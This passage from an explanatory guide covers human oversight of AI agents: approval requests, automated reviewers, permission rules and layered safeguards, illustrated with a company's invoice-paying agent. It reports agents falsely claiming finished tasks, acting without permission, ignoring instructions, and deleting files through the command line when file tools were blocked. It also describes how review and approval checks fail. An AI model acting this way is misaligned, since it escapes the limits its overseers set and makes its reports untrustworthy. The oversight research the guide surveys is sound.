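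| FSB sound practices | Nobody; advice to financial institutions | Approve actions at risk-based triggers | 15 October 2026 | None |
| OCC framework | Nobody; a resource for bank examiners | Intervene, with enough information and authority | 4 November 2026 | None of its own; existing banking law applies |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Nobody; voluntary | Approve high-stakes and irreversible actions | January 2026 | None |

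## Deciding what an agent may do without asking

Except for a few decisions about people, the law lets the furniture maker decide what its invoice agent may do alone. A practical way to do this is to sort the agent's possible actions into three groups. The agent may take some actions freely and only has to log them. For others it must ask, so it prepares the action and a person allows or refuses it. The remaining decisions are reserved for a person, though the agent may collect the papers she needs.

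Putting every action in the middle group is unwise. In *The Interposition Problem*, a proposal posted on a forum hosted by the European Commission, Valente (2026) warns that people who must confirm every trivial step soon confirm without reading. An agent that asks too rarely also causes problems. Suppose a user tells her agent to "handle my inbox for the week", and it replies to an urgent message by committing her to a financial arrangement. She authorised the agent to act for her, but the decision to enter that arrangement was not hers.

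### Sorting the actions

The furniture maker could sort its agent's actions as follows:

1. List everything that the agent's tools allow, including actions nobody wants. An agent with full access to a mailbox can empty it.
2. Reserve for a person the decisions that the law gives to people and those that express someone's own commitment.
3. For each remaining action, establish whether anyone can undo it, how much harm a mistake could do, who would bear the harm, and whether a person would have time to review it.
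4. Leave the agent free where mistakes are easy to undo, or where they are small and fall on the company. Make it ask about the rest.
5. Limit totals as well as single actions.
6. Make the agent ask about any action that is not on the list, and sort again whenever it gets a new tool.

Most of these criteria come from Valente, and they rest on argument rather than experiment.

An action is reversible if someone can undo it with reasonable effort and expense before it does harm. A clerk can delete a draft payment in a second, but once the money has reached a fraudster, the company may never get it back. The company can sometimes make an action more reversible. If its bank holds new payments until the next morning, the clerk has until then to cancel them, so the agent can safely do more without asking.

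When the company estimates how much harm an action could do, it should consider the worst plausible result, because an average hides rare disasters. It should also add up the effects of small actions. Valente points out that an agent can gradually take over a person's decisions through many minor actions, none of which would trigger an alert.

Who bears the harm also matters, since a company has more right to risk its own money than a supplier's. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, argue that affected people, who may never have agreed to the delegation, need their own ways to learn of a decision, contest it and obtain a remedy. A self-employed upholsterer may miss her rent if the agent wrongly withholds £300 from her, while the furniture maker loses nothing, so the agent should ask before withholding the payment.

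Asking is useful only if a person can answer in time. An agent that pays a company's invoices may find one that looks fraudulent at two in the morning, when the clerk is asleep, so the company has to choose the safer response in advance. The agent can hold the payment without asking, because the clerk can release it at nine. If no response is safe without a person, the company shouldn't give the agent that job.

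Finally, some acts matter partly because a particular person decided on them. If the finance director apologises to a supplier for six months of late payments, the apology is worth something because she chose to make it. If the agent writes and sends it without her, the supplier has not really received her apology, however well it is worded.

Valente would reserve for people any act that is both irreversible and important to a person's identity, no matter what the user consents to or how capable the agent is. Examples include ending a significant relationship, making a high-stakes public statement, and entering a binding contract. This list is too broad for a business, where a routine purchase order is a binding contract but has no bearing on anyone's identity. But the principle behind it is sound. A person should decide on an act if it would lose its point otherwise.

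In a reply to a reader, Valente adds creating further agents to the list, because a new agent receives the user's authority but not her intentions. That is a good reason to make the invoice agent ask before it creates a helper, but the clerk doesn't have to set up the helper herself.

For the invoice agent, the result might look like this:

| Action | Main consideration | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Match an invoice with its order and delivery note | Easy to redo | Free |
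| Hold a suspicious payment overnight | Easy to undo, and no time to ask | Free |
| Pay a small matched invoice to a checked account | Small loss, which the company bears | Free, within a monthly total |
| Pay a large matched invoice | Large loss, hard to recover | Must ask |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Every later payment could go astray | Must ask |
| Withhold a disputed payment for weeks | The supplier bears the harm | Must ask |
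| Drop a self-employed supplier for suspected fraud | The law gives her a right to a human decision | Reserved |
| Apologise on the finance director's behalf | Her own commitment | Reserved |

### Scales of autonomy

Published scales of autonomy mostly rank whole systems rather than individual actions. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to Sheridan and Verplank, who devised ten levels of automation for operating undersea machines by remote control. The levels of driving automation later showed that regulators and industry can build rules on such a scale.

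For AI agents, TrustX uses the five levels that Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) proposed in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. Each level describes the user's role, and a request for a report on how generative AI has affected the American economy illustrates all five. At level 1 the user is an *operator*, who plans the work while the agent suggests searches. At level 2 she is a *collaborator*, who divides the work with the agent and can take over its part at any time. At level 3 she is a *consultant*, who gives her views when the agent asks but leaves it to lead the work. At level 4 she is an *approver*, whom the agent contacts only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential. At level 5 she is an *observer*, who can read the logs and switch the agent off but can't otherwise influence it.

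Feng and colleagues keep the model and its tools the same at all five levels to show that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability. A very capable agent can stop for approval before every step, and a weak one can work alone on a simple job. So the furniture maker doesn't have to give its agent more freedom just because the vendor installs a better model.

*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares this scale with three others, by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, Morris and colleagues, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The table's last column applies each scale to an invoice agent that pays small invoices without asking, while a clerk watches, and asks about large ones.

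| Scale | What sets the level | Lowest level | Highest level | The invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | The user's role | User directs the work | User can only watch or switch off | 4 of 5 |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Which tasks the system does independently | One automated task | All tasks, without oversight | 3 of 5 |
| Morris and colleagues | The AI's role | Tool | Fully autonomous agent | 4 of 5 |
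| OECD | Who decides whether an action goes ahead | System only recommends | System acts with no human involved | Low for large payments, medium for small ones |

The OECD's scale fits this agent best because it can assign different levels to different actions. The finance director most needs to know where the line between small and large payments lies, and a single level for the whole agent hides that.

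An agent's level of autonomy is also a poor measure of danger. Feng and colleagues observe that an agent that can earn money on its own after one simple approval poses similar risks to one that needs no approval. Zhu and Cai object to ranking autonomy on any single scale, because a weak model can hold broad credentials and a strong one can have no power to act. They separately assess what an agent has authority to do, how long its goals and permissions last, and how directly its actions affect the world.

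Many products operate at several levels. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, studied the public documentation of 30 agents available at the end of 2025, without testing their behaviour. Chat assistants were mostly at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at levels 4 and 5. Agents for businesses often ran at levels 3 to 5 once an employee had set them up. Four browser agents asked for approval only before high-risk steps such as logins and payments, while three coding tools asked before sensitive operations such as editing files. These products may have changed since, but a buyer should still ask which actions require approval, because the level alone doesn't show this.

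### Control before the agent acts

Feng and colleagues leave open how an agent at level 4 can reliably tell which actions are consequential. Baum and colleagues would have the principal tell the agent beforehand, as far as she can. They draw on Sheridan's description of a supervisor's work as planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. Since monitoring every step would cancel the benefit of having an agent, the principal should put more effort into planning and teaching before the agent starts, and into learning from the results.

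Baum and colleagues call what the principal writes a *normative agenda*. It sets out the purposes of the work, the limits of the agent's authority, the values and duties that should guide it where no rule settles the matter, and the conditions under which it must escalate to the principal. In their secretary example, the research-group leader might write that the agent should keep her correspondence moving, that it may decline meetings but may not share unpublished manuscripts, and that mentoring students is one of her main duties. She might also require it to ask her after it has turned away three students in a week, in which case she would have learned of the problem at the third refusal.

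The leader can't write a complete agenda in advance, because most reasons have exceptions. For example, the agent may normally decline an unsolicited request from a journalist, but not if the journalist is an old collaborator. Baum and colleagues therefore propose a repeating cycle. The leader specifies the agenda, perhaps after trying a draft on simulated mail, and the agent works within it. She then inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda.

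If she reads a week's refusals together, she may discover a commitment she had never thought to write down. She may also find cases where the agent had to choose between two of her aims, and students may object to choices she had considered reasonable. Some of these reviews are best done at the end of the day, and others less often or when her job changes.

The process can fail in four ways, which the secretary agent's handling of manuscripts illustrates:

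- *Specification failure:* the leader never writes down that unpublished work is confidential. The agent sends out half a dozen manuscripts, each to a colleague with a decent reason for asking.
- *Translation failure:* she writes the rule, but the software can't put it into a form that the agent can use. It turns "confidential unless a co-author asks" into a ban on attachments, so co-authors get nothing while the agent pastes whole chapters into emails to strangers.
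- *Compliance failure:* the software represents the rule correctly, but the agent sends the manuscript anyway.
- *Inspection failure:* the manuscripts go out and nobody notices. Either the leader skips the logs, or the logs contain thousands of separate entries that no one could read as a pattern.

Knowing which failure occurred is useful because rewriting the agenda won't help if the agent ignored it. The kind of failure also affects who must answer for the harm.

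Baum and colleagues consider compliance failure the best documented of the four in agents already in use. They cite a study in which Shapira and colleagues attacked live agents to find weaknesses, and some agents reported finishing tasks they hadn't finished. They also cite Kilov and colleagues, who found that language models judge neatly packaged ethical cases well but struggle to pick out what matters from a mass of irrelevant detail. An inbox is full of such detail. Where a mistake would be serious, the leader should therefore set a firm limit that the software enforces rather than rely on the agent's grasp of her values.

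The main objection, which Baum and colleagues concede, is that written rules and regular inspections may create only an illusion of control. They accept that their approach doesn't prevent this, but reply that it makes the pretence easier to detect. An agenda that gives reasons is visibly different from a compliance checklist, and looking for patterns in the agent's conduct is different from merely filing records. The principal also has to answer for harm whether or not she completed the paperwork.

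The reply is reasonable, but it works only if someone checks. An outsider could change one rule and see whether the agent's behaviour changes, and could also ask which rule the company last rewrote because of an inspection. If nobody can name one after a year of inspections, the inspections were probably for show.

### Stages that stay human

Zhu and Cai would let an agent do more as evidence grows that people can limit it, detect its failures and recover from them. Lehle and Kaesmayr (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where AI Must Not Go Alone*, argue that some stages of expert work, which they call "non-delegable junctures", should stay with people however capable the agent becomes. In these stages, people's own judgment sets the standard for good work, so handing them to an agent would remove that standard.

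Their example is qualitative content analysis, a method in which researchers sort interviews or other texts into categories. People must decide which concepts are relevant to the field, accept or reject each change to the categories, and discuss the finished categories with colleagues or the people studied. One agent may propose categories and another may apply them, but the second can't start until a person has recorded that the discussion took place. This doesn't rely on people to notice errors while the agent runs, which they do badly when a system is usually right.

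The argument is strongest for the discussion, which is meant to find out whether people recognise the categories as a fair account. An agent's agreement can't establish that. The argument is weaker for changes to the categories. Lehle and Kaesmayr require each category to be defensible in argument, and a capable agent might defend one well. That stage then stays human only because they have defined it that way. They have not tested their design in practice, and they note that other fields would have to identify their own stages.

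In the furniture maker's case, the agent wouldn't need a person to match an invoice with an order, since that only means checking whether the figures agree. A person would probably need to decide what the company owes a loyal supplier who has started to deliver late. A person would probably also need to approve the agent's agenda, because an agent that set its own escalation conditions would be deciding when it needed permission.

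### When a review pays for itself

The finance director still has to decide how large an ordinary invoice must be before the agent asks for approval. She can start with a calculation based on three assumptions, which she should later replace with her own figures: a review costs £2 (five minutes of a clerk's time at £24 an hour), 0.5 per cent of payments are wrong, and the clerk catches 60 per cent of the wrong payments she reviews. The calculation also assumes that the company loses the full amount of any wrong payment the clerk doesn't catch.

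On these figures, reviewing a £1,000 payment saves an average of £3 (1,000 × 0.005 × 0.6) and costs £2, so it is worthwhile. Reviewing a £300 payment saves only 90p. The two sides balance at:

**break-even payment = review cost ÷ (error rate × catch rate)**

£2 ÷ (0.005 × 0.60) ≈ £667

If the clerk catches only 15 per cent of errors, the break-even payment rises to about £2,667. The agent would then pay a £2,000 invoice without asking. The payment would be no safer than before, but the review would catch too few errors to justify its cost. The company should improve the review or find another safeguard before it raises the limit. It should also measure the clerk's catch rate, because people who approve requests all day may catch far fewer errors than their employer supposes.

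If the company usually recovers half the money from a wrong payment, the break-even point doubles to about £1,333. If fraudsters learn the limit and send invoices just below it, the error rate for those invoices might rise to 2 per cent, and reviewing them would then be worth the cost from about £167. But a lower limit gives the clerk more to review, which may reduce the share of errors she catches.

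The formula compares average amounts of money, so it suits a company that makes many payments and can absorb any single loss, but not a payment large enough to bankrupt the company. It also omits harm to suppliers unless someone adds it. Saving on clerks' wages doesn't remove the upholsterer's right to a human decision or turn the agent's apology into the finance director's own. The director should therefore exclude the reserved decisions before she applies the formula.

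The formula also cannot detect a pattern across payments. If the purchasing manager's brother sends a £600 consultancy invoice every fortnight, each one falls below the £667 limit, and he collects £15,600 in a year without review. To catch him, the company needs an escalation condition based on each supplier's yearly total.

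## Designing approval requests that people can judge

In an approval request, an agent asks a person to allow or refuse an action or plan before it goes ahead. The invoice agent sends one to the clerk whenever an action falls into the "must ask" group. The break-even calculation was based on her catching 60 per cent of the wrong payments she reviews. In a large test published in August 2026, professional software testers caught 13.6 per cent of dangerous actions. Whether the clerk could do better than the testers depends a good deal on how the agent asks.

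### Four ways of asking

A company can have a person approve each action, approve a whole plan, set standing rules, or respond to requests only when the risk is high. Many products combine these approaches.

Approving each action is common, and it gives the person the most detail and the most interruptions. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 agent systems already in use and found some form of approval during the agent's work in 15 of them. They note that a single request to tidy up a program's login code can trigger dozens of prompts, one for each file change or command.

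A person reviews a plan once, before the work starts, when she can still object to the whole approach. But Zhu and Cai point out that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch errors in the values the agent later passes to its tools. For example, "Pay this week's timber invoices" may be a sound plan even if one of the account numbers is wrong.

Software can close part of this gap by holding the agent to the plan. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes a system in which an agent that runs laboratory experiments presents a card with the samples it may touch, the objective, the budget and the method. Nothing reaches the instrument until a person approves the card. After that, the software checks every step against the card instead of asking again. A card for the invoice agent could list forty invoices, the checked account for each supplier and a total of £31,000. If the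 agent then tried to pay a different account, the software would stop the payment.

A buyer should also check whether clicking "approve" does anything besides approve the request. In the coding agent Claude Code, accepting a plan also switches the session into another permission mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). A user may therefore think she is only judging the plan when she is also choosing who will check the later steps.

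A standing rule decides in advance whether an agent may take a type of action. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a pattern in which software first blocks any action that a "deny" rule covers, then allows any that an "allow" rule covers, and sends the rest to a person.

Under the last option, the agent asks only about risky actions, which is how the furniture maker sorted its invoice agent's work. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) also proposes that an agent ask when the next action is ambiguous. This option requires a way to recognise risky actions. A limit on the amount can identify some risky payments. For computer commands, companies increasingly use an automated reviewer, a separate AI model that allows or blocks an agent's actions in place of a person.

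### A planted command and 1,053 testers

The 13.6 per cent comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which defends a change to the company's own coding agent. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour was being tested. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Only the text had changed, so approving the request did no harm.

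Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused. Anthropic's automated reviewer, auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

Testers who saw the command early in a session refused it about 17 per cent of the time. After 50 or more requests, testers' refusal rate was about 5 per cent, while the reviewer's stayed flat. This decline in scrutiny as a person answers many approval requests is called approval fatigue. Fatigue can't fully explain the approvals, because about five in six testers approved the command even early in a session.

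In everyday use, people approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's requests for single actions. Most of those actions are probably harmless, so a careful reader would approve them too, and little can be concluded from the figure alone. Users reject 39 per cent of plans, which are written in ordinary language and concern something they care about, so they evidently read some of what the agent shows them. Many of them may have rejected a plan simply because they wanted a different design, however. The rejection rate is a sign of engagement, but it doesn't show whether users would spot a dangerous plan, because nobody planted one to test this.

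Many users have largely stopped answering approval requests. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets shell commands run without a prompt, and nearly all of them had a rule broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Without automated review, these users' commands would realistically not be reviewed at all.

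Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent under auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because people who turned auto mode on may have differed from those who didn't.

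All of these figures warrant caution. Anthropic sells the product that won the comparison. The testers had no stake in the code, and a developer working on her employer's customer database might read more carefully, or less carefully if she faced a deadline. Some of the decline over a session could reflect differences between the testers who met the command early and those who met it late. The headline comparison also counts only dangerous commands, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent. At Gusto, one of Anthropic's customers, about a tenth of sessions included a block.

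In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, written the day after publication, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that constantly asking people to confirm actions doesn't keep them safe. But he points to the 11 per cent that the reviewer let through and wants independent confirmation of the company's security claims. His caution about the 89 per cent that the reviewer stopped seems right. The testers' refusal rate is harder to dismiss, because even if a real stake in the code had tripled their refusals, they would still have approved most of the dangerous commands.

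### What a person adds behind the reviewer

A cautious company might want both checks. Anthropic reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers refused 6 that the reviewer allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated by subtraction.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
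| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The reviewer missed 116 dangerous commands, and people refused 6 of them, about 5 per cent. With so few cases, the true refusal rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 11 per cent. If a person saw every command the reviewer allowed, the two checks together would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, compared with 937 for the reviewer alone.

People refused only about 15 per cent of the commands that the reviewer blocked, so they did worse on the commands where the reviewer needed a second check. A second check is much less useful when it tends to fail in the same cases as the first.

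Suppose an automated reviewer stopped 89 per cent of the invoice agent's wrong payments. The error rate among the remaining payments would fall from 0.5 per cent to about 0.055 per cent. If the clerk then caught 5 per cent of those errors, a £2 review would pay for itself only on payments above about £73,000, compared with £667 before. These catch rates were measured on computer commands and may not carry over to invoices, but a clerk who routinely checks payments after a good automated reviewer needs to catch more than 5 per cent of the remaining errors for the review to be worth the time.

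The company could instead have a person decide on the actions the reviewer blocks. Claude Code does this in part. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer approach or asks the user, and after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the product returns to manual approval. But testers approved 800 of the 937 commands the reviewer blocked, so a person who gets the same kind of request as before may well approve what the reviewer has just blocked. A request that explained the reviewer's objection might get a better answer, though the experiment didn't test this.

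### How many requests a person can answer

If each request tires the reader a little, sending more of them can let more danger through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, worked this out in a simulation with no human participants. He labelled 125 possible actions of a coding agent, 83 of them as needing approval or a block, and had fixed rules and a language model score the risk of each. Every action above a chosen score goes to a simulated reviewer. She makes no mistakes until she reaches her capacity, and then gets steadily worse:

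**reliability = 1 − 0.02 × (requests so far − capacity), but never below 0.2**

With a capacity of 25 requests, she catches every dangerous action up to the 25th, 60 per cent at the 45th, and 20 per cent from the 65th onwards.

When this reviewer received all 125 actions, 57 per cent of the dangerous ones got through. When she received only the riskiest 64 per cent, that fell to 42 per cent, even though the agent carried out the rest unchecked. With a capacity of 50, the best share to send her was 72 per cent, which cut the danger that got through from 39 to 22 per cent.

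Turan says that this result follows from his assumption about how people tire, and that only a study of real reviewers could confirm it. Anthropic's testers did get worse with practice, as he assumed, but they started at 17 per cent, below the lowest level his simulated reviewer reaches. If real people start that low, sending fewer requests can't help much unless the requests also get better.

Software practitioners describe the same fatigue. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests." In the survey, 48 per cent said they read requests carefully, 34 per cent skimmed them and 21 per cent approved by default. About a third said they had become less careful over time, and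 Salerno and colleagues suspect the true share is higher.

The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so the figures probably overstate how carefully they check. More usefully, about 77 per cent said they check more carefully when an agent wants to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64 per cent said they do so when a request is unexpected. People seem to save their attention for what looks unusual, so they may miss a dangerous request that appears in the same grey box as the forty harmless ones before it.

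Salerno and colleagues also warn against products that use past approvals to learn which future actions to allow. Someone who has clicked "allow" fifty times may have been tired or running late, so the clicks don't show that she wants the agent to stop asking.

### Rules written in advance

People who decide badly in the middle of a task might decide better beforehand. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this idea with 113 people in the United States who don't work in software. Each supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven actions, such as booking a ride to the airport, served the assigned tasks. The other seven, such as reading recent bank transactions or buying a $25 lounge pass, went beyond them.

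One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a language model allowed eight actions and passed ten to the participant. People in the third group first wrote four rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

The group with rules stopped about 40 per cent of unrequested actions, compared with 54 per cent in the group with the model and 60 per cent in the group that decided on every action. After Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, only the difference between the group with rules and the group that decided on every action remained statistically significant.

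The rules failed because most of them left the decision to a later approval request. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and when the assistant did ask, they usually agreed. They had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group. None of the tasks required private information, so a "never" rule would have protected it without interfering with any task, yet only 10 of 35 participants chose one. Under "ask" rules, participants also received 56 requests for actions that they had said before the simulated day the assistant should never take. They approved 24 of them.

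The rules also didn't save much effort. They cut the number of requests from 18 to about 11, but the saving in total time was too small to be reliable once Yan counted the time spent writing the rules. Participants in all three groups felt in control, so a user's sense of control is a poor guide to how well a design protects her.

The second group's results are a reason for caution when a person reviews actions after an automated reviewer. The model passed all seven unrequested actions on to the participants, who approved 46 per cent of them. Participants in the group without a model approved 40 per cent. The requests described each action in the same words in both groups.

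The day was simulated, no real money was at risk, and the study took each person about eleven minutes, including questionnaires. Some people joined the third group later without random assignment, although the result was similar without them. The four categories were also broad. Someone who wants an agent to book her ride to the airport, for example, can't reasonably forbid all spending. Yan suggests narrower rules, such as allowing messages to familiar recipients but requiring approval for new ones. For the invoice agent, the rule "never pay an account that nobody has checked" settles the matter, while "ask about changed bank details" only creates more approval requests.

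### What the request should show

Many requests show a command and leave the person to work out what it does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports and finds that the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had allowed every action to run without a prompt. In 31, the request showed a command instead of its effect on the user's files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) addresses the same problem by requiring approval before a command's effects become permanent and keeping a snapshot that the system can restore.

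An accurate description of a single action can still omit what a person needs to judge it. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) imagine a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has permitted both the tool and the recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. Only someone who knows how the agent made the file can tell that sending it breaks the instruction.

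They tested four kinds of approval request on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each kind. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, and half of the proposed actions were unsafe.

| What the request showed | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
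| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The last version quotes the user's original restriction, lists the exact tool, file and recipient, and adds a short statement that the agent built the file from raw invoice rows and would now send it to the auditor. The person can open the log entries that support the statement, but she still has to judge whether the action breaks the restriction.

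Unsafe approvals fell by more than half from the first version to the last. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. It is uncertain whether arranging the information well helped further. The estimated effect was 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals, with a 95 per cent interval from 19.7 fewer to 3.8 more. Where the violation depended on several linked steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions with each of the last two versions.

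The experiment probably made people look more vigilant than they would be at work. They made a dozen decisions, and half of the actions were unsafe, whereas the clerk may see one wrong payment in two hundred. The better requests also took about twice as long to judge. At 33 seconds each, four hundred payments would take her more than three and a half hours, compared with less than two for the short descriptions. A company can therefore use the better requests only if it sends far fewer of them.

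A clearer screen can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In one of the three user studies reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants with a redesigned screen found an agent's errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. The furniture maker should therefore measure how many errors the clerk catches before and after any redesign, and ignore how much she likes the new screen.

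Salerno and colleagues would have the request also cover recoverability, meaning whether and how someone can undo the action. They would also let people refuse either the specific action or the whole approach. One of their interviewees turned down several requests, then watched the agent carry on by another route and was unsure whether it was still staying within his limits. Most people would want to be able to give either kind of refusal.

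A request from the invoice agent might then look like this:

> **Pay £4,180 to Harlow Timber, account ending 7731**
>
> Your instruction: "Pay only into accounts that we have checked."
>
> This account number came by email on Tuesday and replaces the one ending 2046. Nobody has confirmed it.
>
> The bank will hold the payment until 9 a.m. tomorrow. After that, the company may not get the money back.
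>
> Pay once / Refuse this payment / Pay nothing into this account

### Approving exactly what will happen

A clear request doesn't help if the agent can do something different after the person approves it. European payment law addresses this problem for online payments by requiring that the code a payer enters be linked to the amount and payee she sees. If either changes, the code becomes invalid.

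*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) applies the same principle to agents. A gateway that the agent can't reach receives the exact action the agent proposes and writes the approval card from it. The agent may add an explanation, but only in a box marked as untrusted. When the user approves, the user's phone signs a digital fingerprint of that action, and the gateway carries out the stored action once. If the amount of a payment changes, even by a penny, the agent has to ask for approval again.

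Existing software often lacks this protection. Kodathala and colleagues were able to measure it in eight of the systems developers use to run agents, and in four of those, the action carried out could differ from the one approved.

The tests of their own design used simulated approvers or language models, not people. When 15 language models acted as approvers, the card raised the share of harmful requests they caught from 30 to 98 per cent. The models also refused 16 per cent of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. How often people would catch harmful requests is unknown, and a tired person can approve an accurate card without reading it.

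### Replace the requests or redesign them

Anthropic concludes that an automated reviewer should take over most approvals. It made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans on 14 August 2026, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Wang and colleagues describe the same fatigue, saying that current requests turn users into "OK-button machines", but they want to redesign the person's part instead of removing it. They argue that users write imprecise instructions, and that whether an action is right may depend on circumstances or a tolerance for risk that the user never mentioned. No model can supply that missing information. Their weaker argument is that, as of April 2026, none of the 21 systems they examined relied on a model alone to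 decide whether an action was safe. Anthropic's new default has since weakened that argument further.

Designers of approval requests don't yet have a finished system they can adopt. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents, which the researchers tried out in May and June 2026. The commercial agents often made users choose between frequent requests and an automated reviewer they could barely inspect or adjust. The Claude chatbot, set to "Needs approval", once created an email draft without asking because it had inferred permission from the user's message. These products may have changed since. None of the 21 proposals fully combined little effort for the user, precisely defined rules, and enforcement that doesn't rely on an AI's judgment, and only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

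Better requests would probably help people catch more than the 5 per cent of unsafe actions they catch after an automated reviewer has missed them, but perhaps not many more. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers stopped 45 per cent of unsafe actions with the short description and 76 per cent with the best request. The same proportional gain would raise 5 per cent to about 9. This estimate is rough because none of these studies tested improved requests on actions that had already passed an automated reviewer. Better information might also help the reviewer, as it helped the language models in Kodathala and colleagues' tests, which would leave fewer errors for a person to find.

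An approval request is more likely to work when the person knows something that the reviewer doesn't. For example, a finance director knows whether she agreed to a consultancy contract over lunch. If the agent asks her "Approve payment of £600?", she may click yes out of habit. If it asks "Did you hire this consultant?", she has to remember whether she did, so she is more likely to catch a false invoice from the purchasing manager's brother.

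For routine actions, the evidence favours replacement, provided that independent tests confirm the reviewer's results. The furniture maker could have an automated reviewer check ordinary matched invoices and a fixed rule block payment to any account that nobody has checked. The clerk could approve one payment plan a week that lists the suppliers, accounts and total. She would then have only a few single requests to judge, such as the one from Harlow Timber, and enough time to ring the supplier on a number she already has and ask whether the new account is theirs.

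## Limiting, stopping and undoing an agent's actions

Suppose the clerk never gets the chance to ring Harlow Timber. A fraudster posing as the supplier emails the furniture maker a new account number. The invoice agent treats the change as genuine and starts to pay the fraudster £4,180 without asking anyone. Whether the company loses the money depends on six layers of protection, listed in the order they apply to the payment.

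| Layer | What it guarantees | What it costs | How its failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own identity and narrow permissions | The agent's account can't do what the company hasn't allowed | Set-up work, and tasks that fail for lack of access | Actions in the log that no task needed |
| Isolated workspace | Damage stays inside, if the isolation holds | Jobs fail when they need something outside | Connections to unexpected places |
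| Spending and rate limits | A maximum loss per day | Genuine payments wait on busy days | A run of payments just under the limit |
| Automated reviewer | Nothing for certain, though it lowers the risk | Computing, a short delay and some wrong blocks | Often not at all, unless someone checks what it allowed |
| Stop command | No new action starts | Half-finished work | Actions dated after the stop |
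| Recovery | People can restore whatever the system saved or held back | Storage, waiting and time for review | A missing backup, on the day someone needs it |

### 290 reports of damaged files

Much of the evidence on how these layers fail comes from coding agents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, about agents misusing their access to files. Most came from GitHub, where programmers report software faults. Of the 290, 158 described harm that had already happened, 49 described a demonstrated attack, and 83 described a weakness. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, then had an AI agent label all 290 and reviewed its labels.

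Many reports had more than one cause. The user's review played a part in 105, the program that carries out the model's commands in 218, and the model in 168. In 77 reports, the program's rules covered its own file tools but not the command line, so an agent that couldn't delete a file with those tools could delete it from the command line. In 52, a filter checked the wording of a command instead of its effect. Blocking the usual delete command still leaves an agent many other ways to delete a file.

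The model's most common fault, found in 130 reports, was taking an action that didn't match what the user wanted. In 56 reports, it failed to follow an explicit instruction, sometimes because the program had shortened a long conversation and dropped the instruction.

The study can't be used to estimate how often agents damage files, because people are more likely to post about a wiped drive than about a session without problems, and nobody counted the sessions without problems. But it does show that the faults are varied enough for a single safeguard to miss many of them.

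### An account of its own

If the invoice agent logs in to the bank as the clerk, the bank's records show her name on every payment. Nobody can then tell her payments from the agent's, or cut the agent off without locking her out. With its own login, the agent can have fewer rights than she has. The safest arrangement would let it pay only suppliers on an approved list that it can't edit. The bank would then refuse a payment to the fraudster's account, even if his email led the agent to attempt one.

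Suppose the furniture maker gets tired of updating that list and lets the agent edit it. The agent adds the new account, and the payment passes the first layer.

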